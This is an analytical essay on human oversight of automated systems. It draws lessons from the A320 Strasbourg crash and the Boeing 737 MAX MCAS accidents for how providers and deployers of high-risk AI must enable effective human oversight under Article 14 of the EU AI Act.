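The aircraft's descent rate settled at 3,300 feet a minute. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), it should have been about 800 at the normal approach speed. The aircraft hit a mountain 58 seconds after the descent began. The Commission concluded that for roughly the last 40 of those seconds, the pilots' main displays showed the rate of descent in amber, with the pointer at the end of its scale. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the aircraft was flying too fast and extended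 the airbrakes, but the excess speed was a symptom of the steep descent. With 16 seconds left, he remarked that they would have to watch that the aircraft did not descend, but neither pilot ever tried to stop the descent.

The flight recorder did not store the autopilot's mode, so investigators had to infer it by simulating the descent in both modes, descent rate and descent angle. The autopilot starts to ease the aircraft out of its pitch-down shortly before reaching the selected target, causing a small jolt. In the simulation, the jolt came at about 2,250 feet a minute in descent-rate mode and about 1,965 in angle mode. The recording showed it at about 2,250. Even the steepest angle the dial allowed, 9.9 degrees, would have produced only about 3,050 feet a minute. The Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) concludes that the autopilot was "almost certainly"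 in descent-rate mode.

Nobody established why the aircraft received that command. The Commission of Investigation kept three hypotheses:

- The captain set 3.3 after forgetting to change the mode, or after pressing an identical button beside the right one.
- He meant to use the descent-rate mode but mechanically set the number from his briefing.
- The equipment failed, either in the mode button or in passing the selected value to the autopilot.

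It considered the first two quite probable and the equipment failure very improbable, but could not rule the failure out.

The differences affect what a better design could have achieved. A more prominent mode display would have helped a captain who had forgotten to change the mode, but perhaps not one who knew the mode and entered the wrong number from habit. A window that showed the descent rate in full, as -3300, might have helped either captain. If the equipment had corrupted the value after the captain set it, the window could have looked right, and the crew would have had to notice the descent itself.

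Under every hypothesis, the crew did not notice. The Commission of Investigation gave several reasons, without ranking them, including poor cross-checking between the pilots, a sudden increase in workload, and a display that suited normal situations but was not alarming enough when something was wrong. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted the crew in time. The investigators also thought that the design of the autopilot's controls made certain errors more likely, particularly under a sudden heavy workload.

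### How the dial had passed

According to the Commission of Investigation, French, British, Dutch and German authorities certified the A320 under a shared set of requirements. These already called for flight instruments with a "clear and unambiguous" display and for controls positioned to avoid confusion. A special condition also required the flight deck to show the active autopilot mode by some means other than the button's position.

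When officials inspected the flight deck in December 1987, they postponed their decision on the panel containing the dial until crews had flown with it. Four crews then made 50 real flights and 20 simulator flights, using about a dozen scenarios designed to create a heavy workload. Observers recorded every deviation from good professional practice, graded it by seriousness and looked for its cause.

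They recorded 97 errors, 81 of them in the real flights. Most were minor, and one affected safety. The analysts thought a change to the procedures or the aircraft could have prevented about 20 of the errors. The results led to improvements in checklists, procedures and messages. None of the errors revealed confusion about flight modes, even under a heavy workload. Airline pilots then flew about 100 more flights and raised no objection to the flight deck.

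This was a serious attempt to find problems, but it missed the one that mattered most at Strasbourg, even though someone had already remarked on how similar the two displays looked. The investigators later could not establish with certainty which modes the crews had used. If the crews rarely switched between angle and descent rate, they had few opportunities to confuse the two.

### Why there is no pass mark

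The FAA says that it is "not feasible" to establish criteria for error frequency in these trials, which rules out a limit such as no more than one serious error in 50 flights. As the working group had found, there is no sound method for predicting how likely an error is.

The number of errors in a trial also depends on the scenarios and the crews' training. A trial with no errors may have used scenarios that were too simple, incomplete or unrepresentative. Errors may show that the design needs changing, but they may also result from unrealistically hard scenarios or too little training. A manufacturer could therefore meet a numerical limit on errors by making the trial easier.

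Arithmetic adds another difficulty. Suppose that each of the A320's 70 trial flights had offered a realistic and independent chance of confusing the modes, and that *p* was the probability of confusion on each flight. The largest *p* that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no confusion at all is the solution to:

*(1 − p)^70 = 0.05*

This gives a *p* of about 0.042, or one flight in 24, so even a perfect result would have been compatible with a very common error. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without the error. The actual evidence was weaker than this calculation suggests, because the same four crews made all 70 flights.

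Under the guidance, trials serve mainly to discover possible errors. The manufacturer must state the aims and assumptions of each scenario beforehand and explain any result that does not fit them, which makes awkward results harder to dismiss. This also leaves much to judgement, as Cessna complained when the FAA proposed the rule.

### The dial under the present rule

A manufacturer submitting the same dial today would list the dial, push-button and window as one feature, and setting and monitoring a descent as the crew's task. If the feature were new, it would rate highly on all three scales. One knob with two modes matches the FAA's example of complexity. The button also switches the autopilot's steering from following a heading to following a track over the ground, so it links two tasks that pilots may think of separately.

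The dial would easily satisfy paragraph (a), since it lets the crew set a descent either way. Paragraph (b) would be a problem. Both -33 and -3.3 are legible, but the rule requires a pilot to understand the number in the context of the task, and the two differ by a decimal point. Paragraph (c) would also be a problem, because the same turn of the dial has different results in different modes. Both agencies discuss this kind of control. Under EASA's guidance, crews should have "no confusion" when a selector can set either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and under the FAA's, they must clearly understand that it can set both.

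The manufacturer would also have to address the error under paragraph (d). It could hardly call the mistake unexpected, because it is predictable from general knowledge of how people read numbers. A pilot could recover by selecting a new value or disconnecting the autopilot, but it would be harder to show that a busy crew would notice the error in time. The manufacturer could point to the amber display, but would then need evidence that pilots look at it while concentrating on something else. It could not assume that a ground proximity warning would save the crew on every aircraft, because EASA says that operating rules, not design rules, require such equipment.

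A statement of similarity would not help much unless crews had used a comparable dial safely. A description could show where the controls are. The most convincing evidence that crews would notice the wrong mode would come from a simulator, with a late change of approach, imperfect radar guidance and a briefing in degrees. The manufacturer could start some runs with the wrong mode already selected, so it would not have to wait for a crew to make the mistake before testing whether crews notice it. The guidance calls for scenarios that take crew error into account, but does not require this method.

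The dial would probably need changes to be approved. That is a fairly weak test of the rule, however, because the guidance was written after Strasbourg and describes this type of control. Catching an unfamiliar weakness in a new design would depend much more on whether someone thought of the right scenario.

In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation asked the authorities to clarify the certification criteria for flight deck design, taking human error into account, and to recommend experimental protocols for showing compliance. It also wanted the main display to show the target that the crew had selected. The Commission accepted that the crew had monitored the descent poorly, but thought that similar lapses could happen again whatever the level of training. The present rule provides the clearer criteria. It only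 partly meets the request for experimental protocols, because manufacturers and authorities still have to work out the scenarios for each project.

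## What did the Boeing 737 MAX show about the limits of the aviation rule?

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, almost four years after it adopted the flight deck rule, and the rule was one of the requirements for the aircraft. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, an automatic function that nobody had assessed under the rule repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading, and the crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

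### The function and the two accidents

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS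 moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. In the last six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew used the trim switches to counter these movements but did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. After several nose-down movements, those pilots noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself. The captain cut off its electric motor with two cutout switches, and they completed the flight trimming by hand.

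Nine days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed those switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. The wheel for trimming by hand becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim. The recorded data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and all 157 people on board died. Even a crew that knew the procedure could be in serious trouble if it started it late or with the aircraft out of trim.

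### Where the four seconds came from

During certification, Boeing had to grade what would happen if MCAS operated by mistake. For normal flight it chose "major", the second lowest of four grades, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A lower grade means that the design needs less protection against the failure. Boeing's choice rested partly on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could override it by moving the controls in the normal way.
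- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by retrimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing expected pilots to recognise a stabiliser that kept moving as a "runaway stabiliser", an emergency that already had a procedure. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for all its models. The assumptions were also consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, so the weakness extended beyond Boeing.

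The assumption about time came from guidance for test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces it. The FAA had set up this review, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. A test pilot who triggers a malfunction must wait before correcting it, to allow for the time an ordinary pilot would take. The usual allowance is one second to recognise the problem and three to react. Manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so before the pilot responded it would move:

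*0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees*

Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome that. But the first movement lasted about ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one. At the same rate, that comes to 2.4 to 2.7 degrees. The Ethiopian captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after the movement began, and only partly reversed it. He may well have pulled on the control column sooner, but Boeing assumed pilots would also retrim at once.

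The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's figures, but it found some in which pilots took longer. In FAA experiments, private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance allowed, even for events the pilots expected. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

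The three-second figure goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. More reliable automation gives pilots less reason to watch it closely, which was one of Bainbridge's ironies. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond.

### What the simulator trials left out

Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator, where the stabiliser moved at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would move it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and notice the nose going down.

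However, Boeing triggered the movement directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause it. On the real flights, that reading also set off the captain's stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, as the aircraft took off. It also triggered alerts that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. These warnings all began before MCAS activated, and none indicated a problem with the stabiliser. Pilots usually respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, which is the direction MCAS pushed it. The airspeed and altitude alerts had their own checklists.

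The crews on the three flights each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It cited research showing that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong thing first. It saw a similar problem in the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that blocked airspeed probes were the cause. The NTSB stressed that it did not analyse the accident pilots' actions in its recommendations.

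Boeing's written analysis also had gaps. For failures of the angle of attack sensors, Boeing considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other is wrong. It had already graded that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that Boeing had therefore not examined the effects of a single wrong sensor, although MCAS had made that failure far more dangerous. Boeing also reasoned that repeated MCAS movements were no worse than one, because the crew would fully retrim the aircraft after each. One doubtful assumption about pilots thus led Boeing to leave both long and repeated MCAS movements out of the analysis.

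Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during development to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The NTSB reported that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after this change and left its grade unchanged. But the joint review team found no documented safety analysis of any version of the software after the original, high-speed-only one.

### How a new aircraft can keep old rules

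The FAA first approved the 737 in 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. In 2012, Boeing applied to add the MAX to the 737's existing type certificate. The changed-product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which requirements apply to such a change.

The starting point is strict. The parts that change, and the parts affected by the change, must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. But a manufacturer may propose an older version of a rule in any of these cases:

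- The change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- Meeting the latest version would add little to safety or would be impractical.

Such exceptions make sense because manufacturers would make fewer improvements if each one meant bringing the whole aircraft up to date, and because a part with decades of safe service may not need new evidence. But the exceptions apply part by part, so a review can miss a part that a new system depends on. The MAX's angle of attack sensors fell outside the review because they were the same as on the previous model and adding MCAS did not affect them, even though MCAS depended on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover the parts that affect a change.

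The team concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with human factors and the combined effect of many changes. The FAA had raised the combined effect when it considered how much extra training pilots of the older model would need. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for assessing this effect and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this in January 2016.

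### Did the flight deck rule apply?

Formally, the rule, 25.1302, covered the whole aircraft. The type certificate data sheet, a public document that lists the certification basis, contains exceptions to about 40 other regulations but none to this one. The rule did not exist when Boeing applied for certification, so it was probably one of the later requirements that Boeing chose to meet.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA applied the rule only partially. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule, so nobody assessed its compliance or designed human factors tests for it. Boeing and the FAA had negotiated what compliance would cover, but the public data sheet did not record the limits they agreed. Readers would therefore have thought that the rule covered more than it did, without being able to tell exactly which parts of the flight deck were left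 out.

A separate regulation, 25.1322, governs how an aircraft alerts its crew. The MAX had to meet only some paragraphs of the latest version, including the requirement that crews be able to understand several alerts at once. It did not have to meet the paragraph on limiting the effects of false and nuisance alerts, although a false stall warning was present throughout the emergency on both accident flights. The team reasoned that the flight deck rule could not fully apply to an aircraft whose alerts were partly exempt, because the two regulations depend on each other. The EASA (2025) data sheet shows a similar exception in Europe, where crew alerting on the MAX reverted to an older standard.

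Boeing had argued that new kinds of alert might confuse pilots who were used to the previous 737. The argument was reasonable, since consistency prevents errors, but it assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the older model. Some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the Ethiopian co-pilot had gone straight to the MAX.

### Would the rule have caught MCAS?

The 737 MAX accidents show how easily a dangerous function can be left outside the rule. They don't show that the rule fails when people use it, because nobody applied it to MCAS.

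Boeing could have made a plausible case for leaving MCAS out of an evaluation under the rule. Pilots had no control or display for it, so it was arguably not equipment for their use. When working properly, it is also much like a yaw damper, one of the self-running systems that the FAA's guidance exempts from paragraph (c). But when MCAS malfunctions, the crew has to intervene quickly and repeatedly. The exemption makes sense only if a manufacturer also considers what the crew must do when the system fails.

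Even with that exemption, paragraphs (a) and (b) would have covered the trim controls and the information that pilots need in an emergency. The MAX probably did not meet them for this failure. Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the crew had to diagnose a system they might never have heard of. The rule also requires that trained pilots can do their tasks safely, but this gives little protection if their training leaves out the system that creates the task.

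A manufacturer could also avoid a separate analysis by stating that a system was similar to an earlier one. A military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of MCAS, which is partly why Boeing's engineers did not regard it as new. A statement of similarity in a compliance matrix might therefore have looked reasonable. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that the MAX version differed enough in function and implementation to count as a novelty. It also thought that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column. The review came after the accidents, so this judgement may be too confident. But FAA staff had little chance to make it at the time, because the information that reached them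 was spread across many documents and different groups.

Even if the FAA had insisted on a simulator test under the flight deck rule, Boeing might have used the same scenario as before, with a moving stabiliser and no false sensor reading, and the crews might have coped. The rule lets the manufacturer and the authority choose the scenario, and in this case both accepted the assumption the test needed to challenge.

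With the right scenario, the test would not have needed many crews. The A320's 70 trial flights could not rule out a fairly common error, but a failure that affects a large share of crews is much easier to find. If half of all crews would respond too slowly or in the wrong way, the chance of seeing this at least once among five independent crews is:

*1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97*

The figure of one half is only an illustration. None of the three real crews responded as Boeing had assumed, but three flights are too few to establish a rate. Testing a handful of ordinary airline crews with a false sensor reading and all its alerts would probably have revealed the problem, though testing pilots who expected the failure might not have.

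The rule could have exposed the problem with MCAS, but probably not as Boeing and the FAA were applying it. To find it, someone had to recognise that MCAS created a task for the crew, and then test that task under the conditions a real failure would produce.

There was also a gap between two regulations. Boeing graded an MCAS failure in the safety assessment under 25.1309, which deals with equipment failures. The guidance for that regulation let manufacturers assume correct pilot responses, provided that the design of controls and warnings minimised crew errors. An assessment under the flight deck rule is a natural way to check that condition, but Boeing relied on the assumption for MCAS without one.

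### What has changed since

Boeing redesigned MCAS before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The safety issues listed in the FAA (2022) review summary included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. The new software compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it with the column. These changes make safety depend less on the crew's response, which is a more reliable remedy than asking pilots to respond faster.

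The reviewers also wanted changes to the process, because manufacturers would use it again. The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included having Boeing, and then other manufacturers, reconsider any safety assessment that relied on an immediate and correct response, taking into account every alert the crew might face. The NTSB also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions and for tools that show crews what to deal with first. A 2002 FAA-industry study had reported that no satisfactory methods existed for assessing human error, but the NTSB thought better ones had probably appeared since. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted manufacturers to justify the response time for each failure and to test what happens when pilots do not behave as assumed.

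Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act called for safety assessments that use realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond, and for a programme to educate FAA staff in human factors. It also barred the FAA from approving new airliner designs after 27 December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews decide what to do first. In late December 2022, Congress exempted two further versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, from that deadline because they were still awaiting approval. In exchange, it required additional safety features on MAX aircraft, including another source of angle of attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning.

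The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised 25.1309 and related regulations, and the changes took effect on 26 September 2024. The rule mainly addresses hidden failures, which nobody notices until a second failure makes them dangerous. It also makes the criteria more consistent across an aircraft's systems. The FAA's summary of the changes includes no required response time and no requirement to test crews against several alerts at once.

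The rule does bear indirectly on assumptions about crews. The FAA says the rule addresses four NTSB recommendations. In one of them, from 2014, the NTSB asked for guidance and training to help certification engineers ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in safety assessments of new technology. Those assumptions clearly include how quickly a crew will respond. The FAA says a new advisory circular contains the guidance. But the four recommendations include none of the seven that the NTSB made after the MAX accidents.

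This reform was slow too. EASA had adopted many of the corresponding changes to its version of 25.1309 in October 2003, almost 21 years earlier. Until 2024 the FAA's guidance on these assessments dated from 1988, and the joint review team had called it "geriatric".

Like other new rules, this one applies to new applications, and manufacturers can still add models to an old type certificate. Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737-7* reports that the FAA approved the 737-7 in 2026, eight years after its flight tests began. The FAA added the model to the type certificate it first issued for the 737 in 1967.

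## What does Article 14 require, and of whom?

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a malfunction quickly, and nobody used the flight deck rule to make it test that assumption. Providers of high-risk AI systems will also rely on people to correct their software's errors. Article 14 sets out, in five paragraphs, what these providers must do for the people overseeing the systems. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the article's application. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that they did not change its wording.

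### Effective oversight, and what it is for

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. A review by engineers before release would not be enough.

The Act does not define "effectively". Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a commentary on Article 14 by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law. She organises the requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and the environment they work in. A recruiter who may overrule a score and knows what it means can still fail on the third if they have 150 files to review in an afternoon. Fink also thinks that people are not very good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but are better at procedural tasks, such as giving the affected person a hearing. If she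 is right, a provider that relies on recruiters to re-check scores has given them a task they are likely to do badly.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who can step in without being a necessary link in every decision. That definition fits a pilot watching an autopilot, but it would exclude a recruiter who has to approve each rejection. Article 14 does not support so narrow a definition, because paragraph 4 explicitly mentions systems that make recommendations for people to decide on. The paper argues more convincingly that a person who rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight. It also points out that a threshold for effectiveness is hard to set when nobody has an objective measure of "safe enough".

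Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and data quality. Because oversight is mainly a backstop, a company whose software misreads foreign diplomas should first improve the software.

The paragraph also covers misuse that a provider can reasonably foresee. Whether a use counts as misuse depends on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) takes from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the instructions require a recruiter to read every file, an employer that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 50 is misusing the system. The provider can expect busy employers to try this,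 so it has to plan for it.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider must identify all of these measures before the system goes on sale, including those it leaves to the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the Act puts only minimal obligations on deployers to implement their part. This is a little harsh, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a provider can call for a second reader but cannot decide how long that person gets for each file.

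### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the European Commission's consolidated text, the five points are, in short:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect and deal with anomalies
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- (c) interpret the output correctly
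- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

Point (d) is the easiest to provide for the recruiter looking at a score of 22, since a button that changes the score is enough. Point (c) is harder, because the screen would have to make clear whether 22 means a weak candidate or a file that the software could not read properly. Under point (a), the recruiter should also know that the software has trouble with foreign diplomas. None of the five points mentions how much time the overseer has.

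Point (e) suits a machine with moving parts better than recruitment software. If the software has already emailed 40 rejections, stopping it does not undo them, so a "safe state" might require it to hold all rejections until someone releases them. *Regulating AI Agents* raises a similar problem about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Paragraph 4 presupposes that overseers can follow an agent's actions in real time and that halting or reversing them is technically feasible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent's behaviour is not effective enough, the word "effectively" also obliges providers to design for oversight in advance. Whether reacting is enough is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between agents.

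*Recital 73* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) goes further than the list by calling for systems to include, as appropriate, mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about "if, when and how to intervene". This suggests that the recruiter's system should prompt them to look at the diploma, not just link to the file. A recital helps courts interpret the law but does not itself create a duty.

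### What "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves open

This phrase applies to all five abilities. It might let a provider omit an ability altogether, or only decide how fully to provide each one. The paragraph also does not state what the measures must be proportionate to. Paragraph 3 suggests risk, autonomy and context, but providers will want cost to count too, and the text neither includes nor excludes it. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for adjusting oversight and other controls to the severity and uncertainty of the risk, based on the idea of "reasonably practicable" precautions in safety regulation.

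Paragraph 4 requires its measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", but there is probably a lower limit. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight without that qualification, and paragraph 4 exists to implement paragraph 1. A provider can therefore argue that a simple warning is proportionate for a low-stakes system, but it can hardly argue that ineffective oversight is proportionate.

The provider makes the first judgement, with little guidance so far. In May 2026 the Commission was still planning its guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Commission guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

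### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces at a stadium gate with photographs of banned spectators. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The value of the second person depends on the word "separately". Suppose each checker would miss a false match 20% of the time. If they work independently, both miss it in:

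*0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04*

or 4% of cases. Now suppose that the second checker can see the first one's answer and half the time simply adopts it. Both then miss the false match in:

*0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12*

or 12% of cases. These figures are invented, but the effect is general. The recital asks for little to secure independence. The two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks automatically. Under Article 12, those logs must identify the people involved.

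The requirement applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception covers the uses in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### One system and the duties around it

In practice, Article 14 depends on three other articles. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must identify the risks its system poses, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable. In doing so, it must consider the knowledge and training it can expect of deployers and the context in which they will presumably use the system. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, so it largely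 excludes an employer's decision to halve its recruitment staff.

Article 9 also requires testing before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including those of Article 14. Read literally, this means that a provider has to test whether people can oversee its system effectively. It might decide beforehand that nine out of ten recruiters must notice a misread diploma. The literal reading seems the better one, because a test that leaves out the overseer cannot establish compliance with Article 14. A provider could still argue that Article 9 refers to testing AI systems, not the people who use them, and that the thresholds therefore concern matters like accuracy.

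The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum contents of the instructions for use, including the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, and the oversight measures. Article 26 sets out the deployer's obligations.

Recruitment software shows how the duties are divided. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank's compliance and development teams on an abstract design for such a system. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. Staff make the final decision. Extraction is difficult because CV layouts vary so much, so the misread diploma is a realistic example.

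| Duty | Who owes it | For the misread diploma |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and test for risks (Article 9) | Provider | Measure how often the software misreads foreign diplomas |
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Show the diploma beside the score and flag doubtful readings |
| Inform the deployer (Article 13) | Provider | State that accuracy is lower for these files and that someone should read them |
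| Choose and support overseers (Article 26) | Employer | Assign trained recruiters who have the authority to overrule scores |
| Follow the instructions and monitor the system (Article 26) | Employer | Make sure that recruiters read the flagged files, and watch for repeated misreadings |

If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The European Commission's text of Article 26 also requires the employer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months and to tell applicants that it is using the system. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places a duty on the recruiter personally.

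The provider may have built its software on another company's language model. The provider is still responsible for the recruitment system's compliance, but Punzi and colleagues warn that it may not get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. A provider that does not know when the model misreads a document cannot warn the employer. The employer can also become a provider, for example by putting its own name on the software or substantially modifying it.

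### Being aware of a bias and being less biased

Point (b) names a cognitive bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no earlier EU law that does so. They also found little in the Act's history to explain why it names only automation bias, although people can also err by distrusting an algorithm that is more accurate than they are.

Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is different from reducing it. A banner reading "Do not rely too heavily on this score" might make a recruiter aware of the bias without changing any decisions. Giving the recruiter fewer files might reduce the bias, even if no one becomes more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to notify.

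They also think the Act divides responsibility badly. Research has linked automation bias to the interface's design and how it presents information, but also to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest, yet only the provider's article mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26's requirement of competent, trained and supported overseers implies a similar duty for deployers, to the extent that they control the causes. This is plausible, but a deployer could answer that legislators who wanted such a duty would have written it into the Act.

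Proving a breach would be difficult, partly because awareness is a state of mind. One wrongly accepted score does not show automation bias, since the recruiter may have read the file and agreed. An investigator would therefore need to examine many decisions. Repeating the work as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could review what the overseers had been told and check the timestamps of their decisions. Approving 60 rejections in four minutes, for example, would suggest that a recruiter had not read the files.

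An investigator also has to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from earlier research in which a provider treats its system as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The ratio is:

*0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75*

The result falls below the provider's limit, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts it may have trusted the software too much, or may have reasonably concluded that the difference meant nothing. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage for deciding the matter, and the provider's limit does not bind the overseer.

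Laux and Ruschemeier see another gap in how the Act determines which systems Article 14 covers. A provider may itself conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Automation bias could give that system more influence than its provider intended. The Commission's draft guidelines offer some protection because, under them, human involvement does not change a system's risk class, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

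### Two readings of the same text

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, measures against automation bias must work, and a warning is not enough. They conclude that both providers and deployers should base these measures on current research.

A provider has a good case for the opposite reading. The legislators wrote "remain aware", although an opinion of the European Parliament had used the stronger phrase "overcome such automation bias". Paragraph 1 requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively, not that they do. The provider does not control how tired the recruiter is or how many files the employer assigns, so it would be unfair to fine the provider for the employer's working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier also acknowledge that a provider that fears liability could design its system to make overseers doubt everything. Overseers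 would then overrule correct outputs, and applicants who deserved an interview would not get one. On this reading, a provider complies if it supplies a clear warning, a readable screen and a working override.

This argument is persuasive about point (b) taken alone, but less so about Article 14 as a whole. If most trained recruiters, working in the conditions that the provider expected, still accepted the misread diplomas, it would be odd to say that people can oversee the system effectively. Article 8 also makes compliance depend on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which arguably includes what researchers know about how people use AI. A court could reasonably decide that the provider needs evidence that its design works for typical recruiters, but does not have to guarantee that any particular recruiter will be vigilant.

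### Other ways to require oversight

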